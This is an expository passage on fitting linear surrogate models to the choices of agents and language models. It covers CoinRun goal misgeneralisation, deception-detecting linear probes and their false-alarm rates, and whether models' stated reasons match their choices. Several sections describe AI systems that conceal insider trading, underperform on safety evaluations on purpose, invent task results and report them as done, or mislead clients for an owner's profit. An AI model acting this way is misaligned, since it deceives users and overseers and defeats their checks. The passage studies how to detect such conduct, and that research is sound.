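Different processes can also produce the same actions without any concealment. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

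Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for something other than what the reward was meant to encourage. In the training levels, "go right" and "go to the coin" lead to the same actions and the same reward, so the reward did not favour learning one over the other.

A surrogate can't distinguish them either. Suppose it has two features, the distance to the coin and the distance to the end of the level. The two distances are nearly equal in every training level, so the fit determines only the sum of their weights. This is the extreme case of the interchangeable weights discussed earlier. The surrogate could put all the weight on the distance to the coin, match the agent in every training level, and still mispredict where the agent goes once the coin moves.

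Counting coins is a weak test of whether an agent is seeking them, even when the coin has been moved, because an agent heading right often runs into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent still collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may arise because the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues accounted for accidental collection by calculating how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it.

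Missed coins are stronger evidence than collected coins about which process an agent follows. Suppose a coin-seeking agent would collect the coin in 95 per cent of levels and a right-running agent in 55 per cent. A missed coin then favours right-running by 45 to 5, or 9 to 1, while a collected coin favours coin-seeking by 95 to 55, or less than 2 to 1.

A little variety in training changes what the network learns. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to go for the coin when 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. These results are about training, but a log from such levels would also help in fitting a surrogate, because the two distances would sometimes differ.

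### Cases where the candidates disagree

Researchers can distinguish two candidate processes by building a case where each predicts a different action. Moving the coin separates "go to the coin" from "go right", but the agents might instead have learned to go to the wall, which also stands at the end of every training level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. An agent looking for the wall should stop there or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. If the cases are independent, the true rate is above 97 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

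In a similar experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem in 89 per cent of runs, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Colour mattered more than shape, although the rule "go to the yellow object" does not account for every run.

Researchers have applied the same idea to people. According to Birnbaum (1976), early researchers concluded from high correlations that people add up the evidence when they make numerical predictions. His own data fitted an averaging model instead. If every case contains the same number of clues, the average is just the sum divided by a constant, so a linear model fits both equally well. The two rules can give different predictions when the number of clues varies. Suppose two clues each suggest a score of 8, and a third suggests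 5. Adding the third clue raises the sum from 16 to 21 but lowers the average from 8 to 7, so the direction in which a judge's prediction moves is enough to tell the rules apart.

For the adviser, the equivalent test is to present the same evidence twice, once when the owner profits from bad advice and once when the owner doesn't. This is a single-feature perturbation, as described in the previous section. The honest program gives the same recommendation both times, and the misleading one reverses it. Researchers who can set this condition themselves need one pair of cases instead of about 300, provided the program can't distinguish the test from a real trade.

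It is hard to think of the right candidate explanations to test. Nobody would make the wall permeable without suspecting that the wall mattered. A test like this can reject a candidate, but one that survives may make the same predictions as others that nobody has proposed.

### Separate fits and leftover errors

Researchers who don't have a precise candidate for the condition can divide the log by context, such as the adviser's type of client, the share, or who owns what, and fit a surrogate to each group. If the program misleads in a fraction q of a group's cases, the fitted weight is w(1 − 2q). The weight is w in a group with no misleading cases, 0.8w where 10 per cent are misleading, zero where half are, and −w where all are. The groups don't have to match the condition exactly, but misleading cases have to make up far more than 1 per cent of a group for it to stand out.

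Fitted weights can differ between contexts even when the process is the same. The weight fitted to tanh(x), for example, fell when x varied more. A change of sign is harder to explain with a single process. With one feature, a policy whose output always rises with x can't produce a negative weight in any context, though it might with several correlated features.

The surrogate's errors, or *residuals*, can show researchers where to divide the log. For the misleading program, the residual is 0.02wx in an ordinary case and −1.98wx in a misleading one. The misleading cases are 1 per cent of the log and account for 99 per cent of the squared error. A plot of the recommendations against x would show two crossing lines, one with very few points. For the imprecise program, the same plot would show a single band of points.

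Real policies also depend on features that the surrogate leaves out. If these features move the recommendation with a standard deviation of 0.2w, inspecting every case with a residual larger than 0.6w would catch about three quarters of the misleading cases, and about three quarters of the inspected cases would be misleading. The missed cases have x close to zero, where reversing the advice changes little. In a log of 10,000 cases, researchers would need to read about 100 and look for what most of them have in common.

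This works only if researchers look at the size of individual residuals or at their relation to the product xz. The misleading program's residuals average zero and are uncorrelated with both x and z, so the usual check for a trend against each feature finds nothing.

### Reading the activations

All these tests use the policy's behaviour, so they provide no evidence of misleading behaviour if the condition that triggers it never arises during testing. Researchers can ask a language model for its reasons, but a model that misleads clients may also mislead them about its reasons. Researchers with access to the network can look at its activations instead.

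In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (ICML 2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained linear probes to detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a large language model, using two sets of simple examples. One set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other consisted of responses to short role-play scenarios. They then tested whether the probes worked in more realistic settings, such as a trading agent that conceals insider trading and a model that deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation.

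The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the test. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. With the threshold set so that it flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses.

Even with these rates, many of the probe's flags are false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 responses are deceptive and the probe catches 97 per cent of them. It flags 97 deceptive responses and 99 honest ones, so about half the flags are false alarms. If only one response in 1,000 is deceptive, more than nine in ten flags are false alarms. The false-positive rate could be higher for honest responses that discuss deception, because the 1 per cent figure comes from chat on other subjects and the probe sometimes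 responds to deception as a topic. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues regard such probes as promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

A probe of this kind looks for deception while the model is responding. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, asked whether the activations predict deception earlier. They gave an agent built on the language model Qwen3-14B tasks that it couldn't complete properly, for example because a tool was broken or a file didn't exist. Nobody told the agent to deceive. It could report the problem, or it could guess or invent a result and present the task as done. For each run, the researchers found the first step that revealed which of these it would do, then tried to predict this using only activations from earlier steps.

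Their detector uses a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, to compare a run's activations with two reference sets, one from honest runs and one from deceptive runs. They trained it on 1,500 runs and tested it on 500, half honest and half deceptive. Its AUROC was 0.894 when it used everything before the decisive step, and 0.904 when they removed the last seven of those steps. With only the first step of a run, its average AUROC was 0.51, hardly better than guessing, and with the first ten it was 0.80.

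The rise from near chance suggests the outcome becomes predictable as the task goes on, but it doesn't show that the agent plans to deceive. Li, Guo and colleagues labelled the runs by behaviour, not intent, and they say the signals should be read as predictors of behaviour. By the tenth step, the activations also reflect what the agent has already tried, and an agent that has failed several times may simply be more likely to make something up later. Comparison with a detector that reads only the visible text of the same steps would show how much the activations add.

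A network also doesn't necessarily use everything it represents. An honest advice program might compute whether its owner would profit from bad advice, for instance to warn the client. A probe for that condition would then work equally well on the honest program and the misleading one. To show that a program acts on the information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and see whether the advice changes.

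CoinRun is a real example of this gap. Langosco and colleagues' networks had two outputs, an *actor* that chose the actions and a *critic* that estimated future reward during training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Someone looking at these estimates would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, but the actor moved the agent straight through it.

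Li, Guo and colleagues changed the agent's activations. Whenever their detector flagged a run as deceptive, they added twice the average difference between honest and deceptive runs at every layer. The detector flagged 264 of the 500 test runs. Of these, 216 would have been deceptive without the change, and 121 of the 216 became honest. This is better evidence than prediction alone that the activations affect what the agent does. But the other 48 flagged runs would have been honest, a false-alarm rate of 19 per cent among the 250 honest runs, and the change made 13 of them deceptive. Li, Guo and colleagues tested only one family of models, and they say that isolating the mechanism will take more targeted changes.

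## Linear models of language models' choices

Researchers can also treat a language model as a policy, with the prompt as its state and the answer as its action. A weighted sum needs numerical features, but a prompt is text, so researchers usually write the prompts around a set of features. They describe two options by a few attributes, ask the language model to choose one, repeat this with hundreds of pairs, and fit a logistic regression to the choices.

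Fitting a linear model to a language model's choices avoids two difficulties that arise with agents in games and simulators. The prompts don't depend on earlier choices, so a wrong prediction by the surrogate doesn't change the next prompt. Researchers also write the options themselves, so they can vary the attributes almost independently of one another.

### Two drugs and four attributes

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used such a surrogate to check the reasons that models give for their choices. In one of their tasks, the model chooses the drug that will do more for patients over five years. Each drug is low, medium or high on four attributes, coded as −1, 0 and 1. If d is drug A's level minus drug B's on an attribute, the surrogate is

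log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄,

where p is the probability that the model chooses A. The constant β₀ captures any preference for the option that comes first and has the label A.

The table works through one choice with invented weights.

| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | high | medium | +1 | 1.2 | +1.2 |
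| Safety | high | low | +2 | 0.9 | +1.8 |
| Adherence | low | medium | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Durability | low | high | −2 | 0.4 | −0.8 |

The contributions add up to 1.7. Adding β₀ = 0.1 gives 1.8, so p = 1/(1 + e^−1.8) ≈ 0.86, and the surrogate predicts A. Efficacy has the larger weight, but safety contributes most because the drugs differ more in safety. If the drugs swap labels, the differences change sign but β₀ doesn't, so the total is −1.6 and the probability of choosing the same drug falls slightly, to 0.83.

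Freedman and Toni define the *driver* of a choice as the attribute that contributes most towards the option the surrogate predicts. In this example, it is safety. They then compare the driver with the attribute that mattered most according to the model's output.

### Choices and stated reasons

They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between options from one of three themes: drugs, public policies or software. Each theme had 400 problems for fitting and 100 for testing, and in every problem each option was better on at least one attribute. Each problem appeared in four versions, which combined two attribute orders with both ways of labelling the options, and the model answered each version three times. This gave 4,800 choices for fitting and 1,200 for testing per theme and model setting, or 115,200 and 28,800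 in total. Each answer was a single line with the choice and the attribute that mattered most for it, such as "A. Safety."

| Theme | Choices the surrogate predicted | Stated attribute matched the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 77.9% | 57.4% |
| Policy | 83.2% | 69.7% |
| Software | 80.0% | 55.9% |
| All three | 80.4% | 61.0% |

A rule that weights all four attributes equally predicted only 69.2 per cent of the choices, so fitting the weights improved the prediction. The surrogate's score was also close to the highest possible. Two answers to the same problem agreed on the choice 73.3 per cent of the time, so a rule that predicts the same choice for all twelve answers to a problem can match at most about 86 per cent of them.

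Freedman and Toni also asked for reasons by having the model, in a fresh conversation, score from 0 to 1 how decisive the difference between the options was on each attribute. The highest-scoring attribute on which the options differed matched the driver 61.3 per cent of the time, hardly more often than the direct answers did.

They conclude that the models' choices have a structure that the models can only partly put into words. But the definition of the driver exaggerates the gap between the two columns. When the surrogate predicts the wrong option, the driver is an attribute that favours the option the model rejected, so a model that names a reason for its actual choice can't match it. These cases could account for 19.6 of the 39 percentage points of disagreement. The match could then be as high as 76 per cent where the surrogate predicted correctly.

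Even 76 per cent would not be impressive, because there are few attributes to choose from. If the three levels are equally likely, then in 56 per cent of the problems a given option is better on only one attribute. A model that named a random attribute favouring its choice would match the driver between 59 and 77 per cent of the time, depending on how often it chose the option with more advantages.

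In a further test, Freedman and Toni avoided the problem with the definition by defining the driver from the option the model actually chose. Two models chose between cyber-security plans for a hospital, described by six attributes. The surrogate predicted 84.7 per cent of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89.0 per cent of Qwen3-14B's, while the stated attribute matched the driver in 64.4 and 56.0 per cent of cases respectively. The gap is therefore real, though part of it arises because there are six possible attributes but only two possible choices.

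The results also differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. In the most extreme case, GPT-5-nano without extended reasoning, the surrogate predicted 86.5 per cent of the model's software choices, but the attribute the model stated matched the driver only 36.8 per cent of the time. Extended reasoning improved the match in every theme for both GPT-5 models and for Qwen3-14B. For Ministral-3-14B, the match got worse in every theme, and so did the surrogate's predictions of the model's choices.

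### False report or wrong surrogate

A mismatch doesn't by itself show that the model's report is false, because the surrogate may have identified the wrong driver. Two attributes may also contribute almost equally, so that a small error in the weights changes which one comes first. Freedman and Toni measured the gap between the two largest contributions, again using the option the model chose. The stated attribute differed from the driver in 42.0 per cent of cases in the quarter with the smallest gap, and in 11.0 per cent of cases in the quarter with the largest. Many mismatches, though not all, therefore occur when the two largest contributions are close.

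The question can be read in more than one way. A model that answers "efficacy" in the worked example has named the attribute with the largest weight, which is a sensible reading of "most important". Safety is the better answer because the prompt asks about the particular choice, but it would be harsh to call "efficacy" a confabulation. The reports are also unstable, partly because the choice itself sometimes changed. Two answers to the same problem named the same attribute 62.4 per cent of the time, which is about as often as the reports matched the surrogate.

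To test whether the linear form caused the mismatch, Freedman and Toni fitted two more flexible surrogates. The first gives one-level and two-level differences separate weights. The second adjusts the first towards the choice rate observed for each exact combination of differences, so it can pick up interactions between attributes. The two surrogates predicted 80.5 and 80.6 per cent of choices, and their drivers matched the stated attribute 60.9 and 60.5 per cent of the time. In the three main themes, their drivers were the same as the linear surrogate's in 96 and 93 per cent of cases. Making the surrogate more flexible therefore did not remove the mismatch.

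The best evidence comes from changing the prompts. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the driver and the stated attribute differed, and removed each in turn. The choice changed in 59.2 per cent of cases when they removed the driver and in 36.0 per cent when they removed the stated attribute. When they instead set the attribute to "medium" for both options, the figures were 59.6 and 30.6 per cent. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since the models don't always repeat their choices. But that applies to both attributes, so the surrogate was more often right than the models' reports about which attribute mattered in these cases. The comparison covers only three combinations of model and theme, and it doesn't show which individual reports were false.

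### Weights that researchers trained in

The dispute is easier to settle when researchers know what the weights should be. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. For each character, they drew five attribute weights at random between −100 and 100 and trained the models on 50 choices that followed from those weights. The weights never appeared in the training data, and common sense could not predict them, because the random draw made Macbeth as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

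They then fitted a logistic regression to 50 new choices per character. In separate conversations, they asked the model ten times per character how heavily it was weighting each attribute, and averaged the answers. The table gives correlations.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights and trained-in weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and fitted weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
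| Original model's reports and fitted weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported and fitted, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The surrogate's fitted weights matched the trained-in weights much more closely than the models' reports matched the fitted weights. Errors in the fit explain only part of that difference. If GPT-4o used exactly the weights it was meant to learn, and random error in the fit was the only reason the first correlation was 0.84 rather than 1, the reports would correlate with the true weights at 0.54/0.84, or about 0.64. They would still be well short of accurate.

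Training on accurate reports for some characters improved reports about other characters and about preferences the models had not been trained to have. For 100 new characters, the correlation between reported and fitted weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

A model could still give an accurate report without monitoring how it chooses. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that training on the choices may also have stored a fact about the character's preferences, which the model later retrieves to give its report. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

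Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with the Qwen3 family of models and found a clear case where the surrogate was good but the model's report was false. Early in the training of the 32-billion-parameter model, the fitted weights correlated at 0.82 with the trained-in weights but at only 0.25 with the reported weights. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had trained the model only on choices. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also learned to choose well, but their reported weights ended up negatively correlated with their fitted weights.

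Atkinson and colleagues also looked inside the network for a difference between accurate and inaccurate reporters. They trained 32 pairs of small add-on modules, with both modules in a pair learning the same character's choices. One was added to the early version of the model and reported its weights badly, and the other was added to the later version and reported them well. For each module, they estimated how much each part contributed to choosing and to reporting, and measured the similarity of the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. This suggests that accurate reports draw more on the same parts of the network as the choices do, although the different amounts of earlier training may account for some of the gap. Surrogates fitted to the choices would hardly have differed between the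 groups, since the modules in both had learned nearly the same weights.

These experiments favour linear surrogates because the choices in the training data follow a weighted sum exactly. A model's own preferences may not follow one, and nobody has the true weights to check them against.

### A linear fit to the model's own factors

*LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2025) takes its features from the language model itself. Given a film review, for instance, the model estimates the probability that the review is positive and lists factors behind its answer. The method condenses these to five, each with an importance weight. Chen and colleagues then change the weights slightly at random, return them to the model with the same review, and ask for a new probability. After 50 such changes, they fit a local linear rule, like LIME's, that predicts the probability from the weights.

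Across four models and three collections of texts, the average R² ranged from 0.16 to 0.42. With 50 data points, five irrelevant factors would produce an R² of about 0.10 by chance, so the lowest values are weak evidence of any linear relation. The fit was better at intermediate probabilities. For GPT-4.1-mini on film reviews, R² was 0.585 when the probability lay between 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.386 when it was closer to 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to flat regions near the extremes, where the model's output barely responds to changes in the input. A statistical test rejected the linear form for only 63 of 529 rules, but with so few noisy data points it could easily miss a nonlinear relation.

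They also had a language model rewrite the texts to shift the emphasis between factors, then asked for new weights and a new probability. The linear rules predicted these probabilities with a mean squared error between 0.004 and 0.076, compared with more than 0.11 for always predicting 0.5. A harder baseline to beat would be using the original text's probability as the prediction, since a light rewrite may not change it much.

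LAMP tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent with the importance it claims for its factors. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the rule as a description of the underlying mechanism. A model given "acting: 0.9" in its prompt may well raise its estimate, even if the acting didn't affect its first answer. LAMP therefore can't show whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its choice.

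### Wording, order and setting

A language model responds to the whole prompt, including parts that the linear model leaves out. The order of the options is the best-known example. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, gave models 240 choices between hotel rooms with seven attributes. Several smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, consistently chose the first room whatever it offered. Some of the fitted rules implied that the models preferred to pay more. The researchers excluded these models from the main analysis because weights on the attributes can't describe the choices of a model that ignores them.

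The effect also appears in larger models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) swapped the order of two business models in a rating task, and the results changed somewhat for all three models tested, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. Freedman and Toni deal with this by showing every option equally often as A and as B, and β₀ absorbs a constant preference for one label. Their formula has no term for the order of the attributes, so any effect of that order ends up in the surrogate's errors.

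The choice of attributes also limits what the surrogate can find. Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named it in at most 0.3 per cent of answers, and the surrogate identified it as the driver in at most 1.6 per cent. This is good evidence that the surrogate rarely credits an irrelevant attribute, but the surrogate can't detect an attribute that matters if it isn't among those chosen. If real prompts also named the manufacturer, and the model favoured a company whose drugs tended to be safer, the surrogate would treat safety as a stand-in for the company. LAMP has a similar limit because its fit leaves out any factor that the model doesn't mention.

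Weights can differ between prompts even when the model's priorities are the same, because logistic regression shrinks all the weights together if a new wording makes the choices noisier. Ratios of weights avoid this problem. Reusens and colleagues use *willingness to pay*, which is the weight on an attribute divided by the weight on price, with the sign reversed. If a harbour view has a weight of 0.6 and each extra HK$100 has a weight of −0.3, the view is worth HK$200. For the larger models these values made economic sense, rising for a business traveller whose company was paying and falling for a student on a budget. A good assistant should adjust to the guest in this way, but a surrogate fitted without the guest's description would miss the adjustment.

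Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changed the task around the question and left out the user. Five models made choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has the more interesting culture. The researchers tested every pair of settings for each model and trait. The choices differed significantly in 37 per cent of these 300 tests, where chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive model, with 33 significant differences out of 60, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15.

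In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues fitted a utility to each of 50 outcomes instead of fitting weights to attributes. The broad order of the categories stayed the same across settings, but the exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many lives in one region count as much as one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. Paraphrasing the prompt or changing the sampling temperature had far smaller effects, so a surrogate can fit reworded prompts and still have the wrong weights for a news article.

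All five models favoured richer countries more when asked the bare question, with no task, than they did on average across the settings. This means the bare question is not a neutral baseline either, yet experimenters who fit surrogates to language models mostly use bare prompts.
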